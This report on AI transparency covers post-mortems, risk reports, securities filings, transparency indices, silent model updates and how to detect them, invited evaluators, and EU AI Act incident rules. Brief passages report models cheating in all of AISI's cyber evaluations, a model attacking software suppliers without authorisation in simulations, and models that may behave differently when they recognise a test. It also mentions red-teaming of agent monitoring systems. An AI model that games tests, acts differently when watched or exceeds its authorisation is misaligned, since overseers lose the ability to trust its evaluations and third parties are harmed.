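The company also chooses which cases to publish. A threat report includes only cases the company caught, so readers cannot tell whether five cases were five out of six or five out of 5,000. Dramatic cases also advertise the skill of the company's investigators and the power of its model. It would help if the company also reported how many investigations it finished in that period, including those it did not write up, and how long each abuser had been active before it stopped them. Neither number should reveal much about its methods. A developer that takes three months to notice an extortion campaign has a more serious problem than one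 that takes two days, even if their reports are equally detailed.

### Post-mortems of faults

In a post-mortem, a company explains what went wrong, when it happened and how it fixed the problem. Anthropic's account of its August 2025 faults included dates, causes, the share of requests affected and the reasons its checks had missed the problems. OpenAI was similarly candid about its mistakes in its account of the GPT-4o update. Readers learn far more about a particular failure from a post-mortem than from a table of test scores, and other developers can check whether their own systems have the same weakness.

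Publishing an explanation of a problem adds a moderate amount of work, since engineers have to find the cause anyway. Most of the added work is writing for outsiders and clearing the text with lawyers.

A detailed post-mortem is hard to fake, because customers have their own records of what happened, but a company can much more easily choose not to publish one. OpenAI's post-mortem and Anthropic's two, on the August 2025 faults and on Claude Code, all followed public complaints, so outsiders have little idea how many faults the companies found and fixed without anyone noticing. Those fixes could be a sign of good monitoring, but some of the faults may have caused harms that nobody traced back to the product.

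A company could commit in advance to a rule for when it will publish. For example, it could promise a post-mortem for any fault that affects more than 1% of requests for a day. One of Anthropic's August 2025 faults would have stayed below that threshold for more than three weeks, so the rule should also set a limit on the total number of users affected. Even with that limit, the rule would probably not cover the refund chatbot, whose fault affected only customers with broken shoes. For specialised products, the seriousness of the loss is a better trigger than the share of traffic.

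### Periodic risk reports

A risk report gives a developer's overall view of the dangers its models pose and is not tied to one release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for catastrophic risks, requires such reports and sets rules for their timing, contents, redaction and external review. Anthropic introduced the reports in version 3.0 of the policy, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the most significant update so far. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026.

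Publishing risk reports twice a year is probably close to the practical limit, because each one takes a lot of expert work to write and outside reviewers need time to read it. The reports suit questions whose answers change over months, such as whether AI is speeding up the company's research or whether its safeguards still match its models' abilities. They are much too slow for warning customers about a faulty update, and the policy is not meant to cover everyday harms such as lost refunds.

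Redaction can greatly reduce what readers learn from a report. The public version of the February report omitted five passages, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The August report put the acceleration of AI progress at "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated from the unredacted version that the factor was 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate if the factor had been 1.2. A range, such as 1.9 to 2.0, would have shown readers how close the company was to its own limit.

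Microsoft's annual Responsible AI Transparency Report, which began in 2024, mainly describes the company's procedures and tools. This helps customers understand how Microsoft works, but it is weaker evidence of how much risk remains after the procedures are followed.

### Statements to investors

In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met one of its own safety thresholds. It was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and US law required it to file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

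The threshold concerns AI that accelerates AI research. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the baseline rate. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the researchers' productivity might not be enough, since progress also depends on things such as computing power.

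| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original S-1 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
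| November 10 | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible because the system card was about one model and the filing was about the direction of the company's research. A reader who followed only system cards would have missed the news, which is a good argument for some form of disclosure that isn't tied to a product. Two days after the filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

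The filing gave investors a conclusion but little of the evidence for it. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Some of the relevant forecasts are confidential, and Anthropic had also redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

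Even so, securities filings have two advantages over a company's web pages. A company that misleads investors about something important can face lawsuits and penalties. The SEC also keeps each dated version, so anyone can see what changed. Anthropic's second amendment dropped an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Readers could easily have missed that deletion on an ordinary web page. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed a week later, making four versions in just over three weeks.

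The SEC does not vouch for the contents of a registration statement. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has passed judgement on the document's accuracy. Companies also protect themselves by listing almost everything that could go wrong. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the original filing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" alongside more usual business risks. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger and consisted mostly of repetitive boilerplate.

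Readers can also miss important safety news among the financial results. The summary at the top of Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, covers the first amendment's revenue, loss and computing commitments before the new text on AI safety.

Listed companies must keep filing reports after they sell shares to the public. Krishna Rao's *SEC Form 4* (2026) records that Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, sold shares on November 27, so the company now has these continuing duties. It must file quarterly and annual reports, and report certain events within four business days. Those events include serious cybersecurity incidents but not the crossing of AI safety thresholds. Disclosure also depends on what matters to a company's investors. A fault that costs thousands of shoppers a refund would be far too small to require it, and a failure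 that could threaten Anthropic's business might barely affect the value of Google's parent company.

### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

Wan and colleagues' index is the most systematic comparison of what developers disclose. Its 100 questions cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. The researchers contacted 23 developers in 2025, and seven submitted reports on their flagship models, down from 14 in 2024. The researchers searched public documents to assess six others, including Anthropic and xAI.

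An AI agent searched for the same information about those six companies. On an average of eight questions per company, it missed something the researchers had found, but on 13 it found something extra. It also returned irrelevant material, so experts had to check its work. Outside groups may be able to track scattered disclosures much more cheaply this way if they keep people who can judge the results.

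Two researchers independently scored each company on each question. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then challenge the scores or disclose more, which raised their scores by 9.71 points on average. The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

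The average had been 58 in 2024, but that comparison exaggerates the decline. The researchers replaced or revised all but nine of the questions, made some of the standards stricter, and scored several companies for the first time. Fewer companies wrote their own reports, which tends to lower scores because outsiders can miss information. Some companies did disclose less than before. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

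Seven of the questions form a new group on monitoring after release.

| Indicator | What the company must disclose or do |
|---|---|
| AI bug bounty | Run a public programme that rewards people for finding flaws in the model |
| Responsible disclosure policy | Define how outsiders can report flaws |
| Safe harbour | State its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers |
| Security incidents | Disclose major security incidents that involve the model |
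| Misuse incidents | Disclose incidents of misuse |
| Coordination with government | Coordinate evaluation with government bodies after release |
| Feedback | Offer a way to send feedback and summarise the main kinds it receives |

The companies met three of the seven on average.

| Indicators met | Companies |
|---|---|
| 7 | IBM |
| 6 | Writer |
| 5 | AI21 Labs, OpenAI |
| 4 | Amazon, Anthropic |
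| 3 | Google, Mistral |
| 2 | Meta |
| 0 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, xAI |

These scores measure openness about monitoring more than monitoring itself. A company could earn four of the points without publishing a finding, through its bug bounty, its two policies for outside researchers and its work with governments. OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic because Anthropic had not disclosed some key terms of its bug bounty. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI published much more than Anthropic about effects on users' mental health, but no indicator covered that subject.

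Yes-or-no scoring also ignores how useful a disclosure is. One indicator outside the monitoring group covers statistics on how often a company enforces its usage policy. Anthropic earned that point, although its count of banned accounts had no denominator. A company can also earn some points by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the organisation that holds it. That explanation is honest, and a regulator can learn from it whom to ask, but the public still doesn't get the figure.

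The index is therefore more useful for identifying companies that disclose almost nothing than for comparing those with middling scores. The wide range of scores also weakens the argument that competition makes disclosure impossible. IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do, but OpenAI, which has one of the largest consumer products in the world, met five of the monitoring indicators.

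### Which forms are worth having

A small software firm could produce a change log and an occasional post-mortem, the two forms that would have helped the shoe shop most. A large developer can reasonably produce all the forms. The ranking below goes from most to least useful for people and businesses that rely on an AI product. Someone mainly concerned about catastrophic risks would put risk reports first.

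| Form | Practical frequency | Usefulness | Cost | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Change logs, with system prompts | At every significant change | High, because users can connect a fault with a date | Low | Moderate: vague entries and omissions |
| 2. Post-mortems | Within weeks of a serious fault | High, because they explain the cause and the remedy | Moderate | Moderate: details are hard to fake, but silence is easy |
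| 3. Statistics on use and misuse | Every three to six months | High with a denominator and a sampled error rate, low without them | Moderate | High: flattering units and definitions |
| 4. Refreshed evaluations | Monthly, and at each new version | Moderate, because tests differ from real use | Moderate | High: selective tests and training to the test |
| 5. Amended system cards | When there are new tests or findings | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate: selective updates |
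| 6. Periodic risk reports | Every six months | Moderate for most users, high for severe risks | High | Moderate with external review, high without it |
| 7. Reports on malicious users | Every few months | Moderate, mainly for security teams | High | High: the company chooses the cases |
| 8. Securities filings | Quarterly and annually once listed | Low for most users, occasionally high for major changes | Low beyond the filings already required | Low for false statements, high for vague ones |

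## Can outsiders check that published results describe the system in use?

Outsiders mostly cannot check that published results describe the system in use. They can often detect that an AI system has changed, but no large developer gives them a way to confirm that the model answering their questions is the one described in its system card. Companies give a few independent evaluators internal access, but so far those evaluators have mostly examined other matters, such as how dangerous a model could be.

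### How a system changes without notice

A silent update is a publicly undisclosed change that materially affects how a system in use behaves. The software firm's new instruction to the refund chatbot would be one if the firm didn't disclose it publicly. The firm might leave it undisclosed without meaning to hide anything, since its engineers may adjust the product every few days and think most of the changes too small to announce.

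In *Silent Updates*, published in August 2026, Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall divide such changes into three layers. At the model layer, a company may train the weights further, swap in a smaller model trained to imitate the original, or store the weights less precisely to save money (quantisation). At the system layer, it keeps the same weights but changes the system prompt, the filters, the router, the tools or the amount of computing allowed for each answer. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its application programming interface (API), the connection through which other companies' software uses the model.

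A test of one surface may therefore reveal little about another. A journalist might test the chatbot, while a hospital's software uses the API with different instructions and filters. Seven developers in the study offered both a chatbot and an API, and none disclosed which dated version its chatbot was running. Cloud hosts also differ from developers' own APIs. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's API does not. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, but Amazon's hosting service listed the model for another 143 days.

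*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which is about fairness audits of hosted models, uses "product drift" for cases in which a provider replaces or removes the model behind a name, and "version drift" for cases in which the provider keeps the same model but changes how it delivers it, for example by adjusting a safety filter. A customer can avoid most product drift by calling a fixed snapshot instead of a general name, at least until the provider retires the snapshot, but version drift can affect the snapshot too. The provider alone decides when either kind happens, and either could make last year's audit of a hiring tool out of date.

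### Scoring nine developers and seven hosts

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on 29 questions. The questions covered version names, change logs, retirement of old models, safety tests and whether outsiders can repeat a measurement. They also scored seven hosts, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, on four further questions. One rater assigned the scores using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. The researchers searched for counterexamples whenever all nine developers scored zero on a question.

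The developers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with eight.

| What an outsider could find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A change log | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can call by name | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that general names currently point to | 2 of 9 |
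| A safety document that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to link an API response to the evaluation of the model behind it | 0 of 9 |

Most of the change logs recorded launches and prices fairly reliably, but only three or four developers (the paper gives both numbers) documented changes in an existing model's behaviour. Two flagged changes relevant to safety.

Outsiders cannot always match published results to the system in use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but businesses that use the API call dated snapshots, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card does not specify which snapshot produced which scores, so a hospital choosing a snapshot cannot tell from the card whether any of the scores apply to the version it would use.

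Anthropic was the only developer that named the snapshot it tested. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released version, but some results on dangerous capabilities were the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those scores don't describe the product customers use.

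Naming the snapshot would not let outsiders confirm which system is in use, because the provider chooses the name that appears in an API response. A company could change the system prompt or loosen a filter without changing the name.

A simpler problem is that a model can change while its name stays the same. The name "deepseek-chat" has been available since May 2024, and over nineteen months the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. A firm that wrote the name into its software at the start would have moved from model to model without changing its code. DeepSeek recorded the upgrades in its public release notes, so they were not silent updates by the study's definition. But a customer who didn't read the notes could easily have assumed the model had not changed.

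### Fixed versions are feasible

Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each version of a model by a content hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. Old versions remain available under their own hashes, so someone who tests a model in March can record its hash and run the same version in September.

Abraham and Bucknall rightly take this as proof that companies can fix and identify versions if they choose to. They also say that an evaluator could use the hash to verify that the model is identical, bit for bit. That holds only if Replicate runs the files that the hash refers to, which a remote customer cannot check. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can calculate the hash independently, so the problem mostly concerns models that run on somebody else's machines.

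Companies could publish hashes with little risk to their secrets, since nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from a hash. The hash would have to cover the system prompt and filters as well as the weights, or a company could change the prompt or filters without changing the hash. Together AI, another host, already publishes the numerical precision at which it serves each model. None of the other six hosts did.

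### What the scores leave out

A low score means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that a company misbehaved or lacks good internal records. They did not find any developer serving a different model from the one it had tested, but the study wasn't designed to detect this. They gathered much of the evidence around May 2026, so some companies may have improved since. Meta's API was open only to selected users for part of that time, which limited what the rater could check.

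Relying on a single rater is a weakness because some questions call for judgement. The co-author's audit could catch unsupported scores, but it is weaker than having a second person score everything from scratch. The totals also combine items of very different importance. For example, a developer can earn points for giving customers long notice before it retires a model. The zeros deserve more attention than the ranking because they don't depend on how anyone weights the questions, and a single counterexample would have disproved them.

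### When a company should have to disclose a change

AI rules often require new documents or tests after a "material" or "substantial" change, but rarely define those words by a measurable change in the system's behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead.

| Trigger | What would set it off | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or in refusals on a fixed set of safety questions, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
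| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, router, tools, information sources or computing budget | Record and disclose it within a fixed period |

Only the component trigger would be likely to catch the fault in the refund chatbot, because the model's abilities had not changed and a general set of prompts is unlikely to include a question about shoes that split in the third month. This trigger is also the easiest to enforce, since engineers know when they have edited a prompt, while the other two require someone to design and run tests. But it could produce many trivial entries. A log of 40 small edits a month would be more useful if each entry gave the expected effect on users.

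Companies may also optimise for the test set, as they can with published evaluation scores. If an update fails a known set of drift prompts, engineers will probably revise it until those answers stay within the limit, while answers to other questions change more. Abraham and Bucknall accept that changing the prompts regularly and letting qualified outsiders keep some secret would reduce this problem but not remove it. They also present their numerical thresholds as illustrations and leave open who should decide which behaviours matter.

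### How an outsider can detect a change

An outsider can look for changes in a model without the company's help. They write a set of prompts with answers that are easy to mark, send them to the same named model with the same settings, save the answers, and repeat the exercise later. Researchers were studying changes in commercial machine-learning APIs by 2021. In a 2023 paper, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou applied this approach to ChatGPT. Their work is now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are long out of date.

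Suppose a model answers 84% of 500 prompts correctly in March and 78% in April. If the two sets of answers are independent, the average success rate is 81%, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.81 × 0.19 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.0248.

Dividing the fall of 0.06 by 0.0248 gives a *z* score of about 2.4. If the model had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, less than 2% of the time.

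With a fixed set of prompts, the tester can do better by counting the prompts whose results changed. The fall from 420 correct answers to 390 might consist of 50 prompts that went from right to wrong and 20 that went from wrong to right. If the model had not really changed, those two numbers should be about equal. The score is now (50 − 20) ÷ √(50 + 20), or about 3.6. If the model is erratic and the numbers are 100 and 70, the score is only 2.3.

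Frequent testing creates a different problem. A tester who raises the alarm whenever a result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time will, by design, be wrong in one test out of 20 when nothing has changed. Over 30 independent daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79, or 79%.

To keep the chance of any false alarm in the month to about 5%, the tester would have to ignore *z* scores below roughly 3.1. By the simpler calculation, the fall from 84% to 78% would then count only if the tester ran about 850 prompts a day instead of 500. One bad day out of 30 is therefore weak evidence for a public accusation.

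Newer methods are far cheaper because they don't mark answers. Many APIs can return the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers shift when the weights change, even if the model still picks the same word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests a single token at a time and compares the average log probabilities. It could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

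The method needs an API that reveals log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the harder case in which a user can only send prompts, set the randomness of the answers and read them. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) offers a low-cost way to test resellers, which could save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model for the one the customer paid for.

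Very sensitive tests can also detect changes too small to matter, since one step of training may not alter any answer in a way that a user would notice. They are best used as an inexpensive first check, followed by a fuller test of behaviour when they detect a change.

The fuller test can also miss changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire that reports its margin of error and, when it finds no drift, how large a drift could have gone undetected. The researchers deliberately changed a model by training it on data that included harmful material. When 75% of the data was harmful, the model's answers drifted by 30 percentage points if it answered without reasoning first, but a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of that drift. A single overall score would also have missed the change, because the drift was concentrated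 in a few traits. It is still unclear whether reasoning hides drift as well in larger models, and the questionnaire cannot detect drift in a model that recognises the test and behaves differently during it.

The provider might also recognise the test. The same 500 prompts arriving from one account every morning are easy to spot, and a dishonest company could send them to a better model. Testers can make this harder by using ordinary accounts and varying when they send the prompts. Testing its own rules is probably more useful to a business customer than copying a researcher's prompts. Fifty questions about returns, ten of them about faulty shoes, would have caught the refund error the day after the update.

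### Permission to test and report

Testers may also be breaking their contracts. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as having terms of service that restrict benchmarking, but only Cohere explicitly forbids using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader clauses about competing products. A company could plausibly apply these to benchmarking, though it's not obvious that an academic who publishes test scores is building a competing product.

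A vague clause can still discourage people who can't afford a lawyer or who need to keep their account. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its API under a clause of this kind, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. A higher score for openness doesn't seem to go with fewer restrictions on testing. Cohere had the highest score as a percentage of the points available to it, while Meta and AI21, which have no such restriction, had the two lowest.

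Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal safe harbour for people who test AI systems in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. Requiring them to publish their methods is reasonable if they can keep some prompts secret. They should notify the provider after the test but before publication, so that the provider cannot prepare for the test.

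The ban on commercial purposes looks too strict. The software firm behind the refund chatbot has a better reason than most academics to check whether its supplier has changed the model, but its purpose is entirely commercial. A law could instead protect customers who test a service they pay for, and exclude those who use the answers to train a rival model.

Safe harbours matter for reporting flaws as well as for measuring drift. A prompt that gets past one model's safeguards may work on several others, but the person who finds it may have to contact each company separately, and some have no clear way to receive reports. With shared reporting, that person would fill in one form. A coordinator would send it to every developer whose models might have the flaw and agree a date for publication. Computer security has worked in roughly this way for years. In September 2025 Britain's AI Security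 Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre published a study of how far those practices could apply to AI safeguards.

Unannounced model updates would make a system for reporting flaws harder to run. If a company replies that it can't reproduce a flaw, the reporter cannot tell whether the company fixed it, changed the model for some other reason or barely tried to reproduce it. Each report would need to include the model snapshot, the date, the settings and the number of attempts that succeeded.

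### Evaluators whom companies invite

Invited evaluators can see things that no test through an API would reveal. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has tested models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR has also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and a joint team from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

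In November 2026, METR concluded its most detailed inspection so far with an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on matters such as computing, staffing and test scores. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

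METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's internal index of test results, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain.

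Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the key evidence. According to METR, Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the removed material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing speed-up to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the full version.

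Anthropic's reason is plausible. Details of how it trains models would be valuable to competitors, and anyone worried about the speed of AI development should hesitate before spreading them. But the same redactions could also hide evidence that was merely embarrassing, and the public can't tell the difference. As partial protection against this, METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

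METR could make a more pointed criticism because it had access to both versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

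No outsider could have found that discrepancy by testing Claude. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR also tests publicly available models, which requires much less cooperation. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the acceleration becomes clear only when the data include models that Anthropic has not released. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps to build better AI.

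Invited evaluators depend on the company's goodwill, because it can decline to invite a critical evaluator again. The terms of access also vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's team saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR has still criticized Anthropic's work. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

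Outside access also creates a security risk for the companies. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### What a public body can test

AISI is part of the British government, so it doesn't need the companies' money, but it has relied on developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI to give it early access voluntarily. It publishes many of its results, including unflattering ones. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

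AISI's best-known recent test produced a published result that clearly does not describe the system in use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. AISI had tested a pre-release version of that model from November 10 to 13, with its cyber safeguards switched off.

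This was the right way to find out what the model could do if somebody got past its safeguards, and AISI made clear that the results don't reflect public use. To find out whether an ordinary customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra to attack it, a bank would need a test of the released version with its filters on, repeated whenever OpenAI changes them. Careful testers can also get misleading scores. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

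METR or AISI could check fairly cheaply whether the system in use matches the one tested, if developers agreed to it. A company would give the evaluator hashes of the weights, system prompt and filters it had tested for its system card. The evaluator would then visit without warning, hash what was running on a random sample of the company's servers, and publish whether the hashes matched. Unlike METR's evidence on research speed, the result would reveal almost nothing to a competitor. Products with several models and a router would need a list of approved hashes. An honest company would sometimes fail the check because it had just fixed a bug, so the evaluator would have to compare any mismatch with the change log before calling it an undisclosed update.

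## What does European Union law require?

European Union law requires developers to monitor some AI systems after release and report serious failures, but it requires them to publish very little of what they learn. The AI Act has one set of duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. The duties for models already apply, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Most of the duties for high-risk systems will start in December 2027 or August 2028, because the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July, postponed them.

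Whether a system is high-risk depends on what people use it for, not on its technology. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists examples such as exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. The shoe shop's refund chatbot is not on the list, so this section uses a hypothetical hiring tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. A software firm sells it to 200 employers.

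### Monitoring a high-risk system

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires the software firm, as the provider, to collect, record and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as the tool is in use. This lets the firm check that the tool still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Where relevant, the firm must also study how the tool interacts with other AI systems, which for a hiring tool might include the chatbots that applicants use to write their CVs.

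The firm must keep its monitoring plan, with the rest of its technical documentation, for ten years in case an authority asks for it. Article 72 does not require the firm to publish the plan or the findings.

The article also gives the firm no clear right to its customers' data. It refers to data that deployers "may" provide. The 200 employers know whom they hired and how those people performed, but the firm doesn't, so a careful firm would write data sharing into its contracts.

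The original Act required the Commission to adopt a compulsory template for monitoring plans by February 2, 2026. The Omnibus replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027. The stated aim is to let providers design monitoring that suits their organisation. That is reasonable for a small company, but regulators will find it harder to compare two hiring tools if one firm records errors per applicant and the other records complaints per employer.

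### Reporting serious incidents

A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm, which Latham & Watkins (2025) also set out in their summary of the Commission's draft guidance:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
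- serious harm to property or the environment

For the hiring tool, the most likely harm is a breach of fundamental rights. If it ranks women below equally qualified men, employers who follow its rankings may break discrimination law, even though nobody is injured.

The European Union's *Article 73* requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests across several countries. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

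Suppose an employer notices the bias against women on March 6, 2028. The employer must tell the software firm "immediately", which means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). If the firm hears on March 7, it has 15 days, until March 22, to report to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale. (The wording could also be read to start the 15 days when the employer finds out, which would make the deadline March 21.) The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also inform the Commission and the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, but Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the women whom the tool ranked too low.

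The firm must investigate without delay, but it must inform the authority before changing the tool in a way that could hide the cause. The rule makes sense for software because an engineer who quickly fixes a fault may also erase the evidence.

Article 73 covers much less of medicine and transport than its definition suggests. Makers of AI medical devices only have to report breaches of fundamental rights under it, because device law already covers injuries. Articles 72 and 73 do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. Since the Omnibus, they no longer apply directly to machinery either, but the Commission must add equivalent monitoring and reporting requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. A robotaxi crash or a missed bleed on a brain scan would therefore be reported to other regulators under other rules.

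The European Commission's guidance on Article 73 was due by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting form on September 26 and held a consultation until November 7 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026.

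### What employers and other deployers must do

The 200 employers also have duties under Article 26. They must use the tool according to its instructions, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If they think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authority. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. An employer that cannot reach the provider must take over the provider's reporting duty.

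Employers must also tell applicants that they are using the tool. Applicants learn from this that a machine has ranked them, but not how often it gets the ranking wrong.

Some deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt. The deployer sends the results to the authority and updates the assessment if something relevant changes. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission published a draft template for these assessments in November 2026 and will take comments until January 15, 2027.

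### The public database

The Act's main public record of high-risk systems is an EU database. An applicant could look up the hiring tool and find its maker, its purpose, its instructions for use and whether the maker has withdrawn it. The entry does not have to include incidents, error rates or anything else from the monitoring file. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see.

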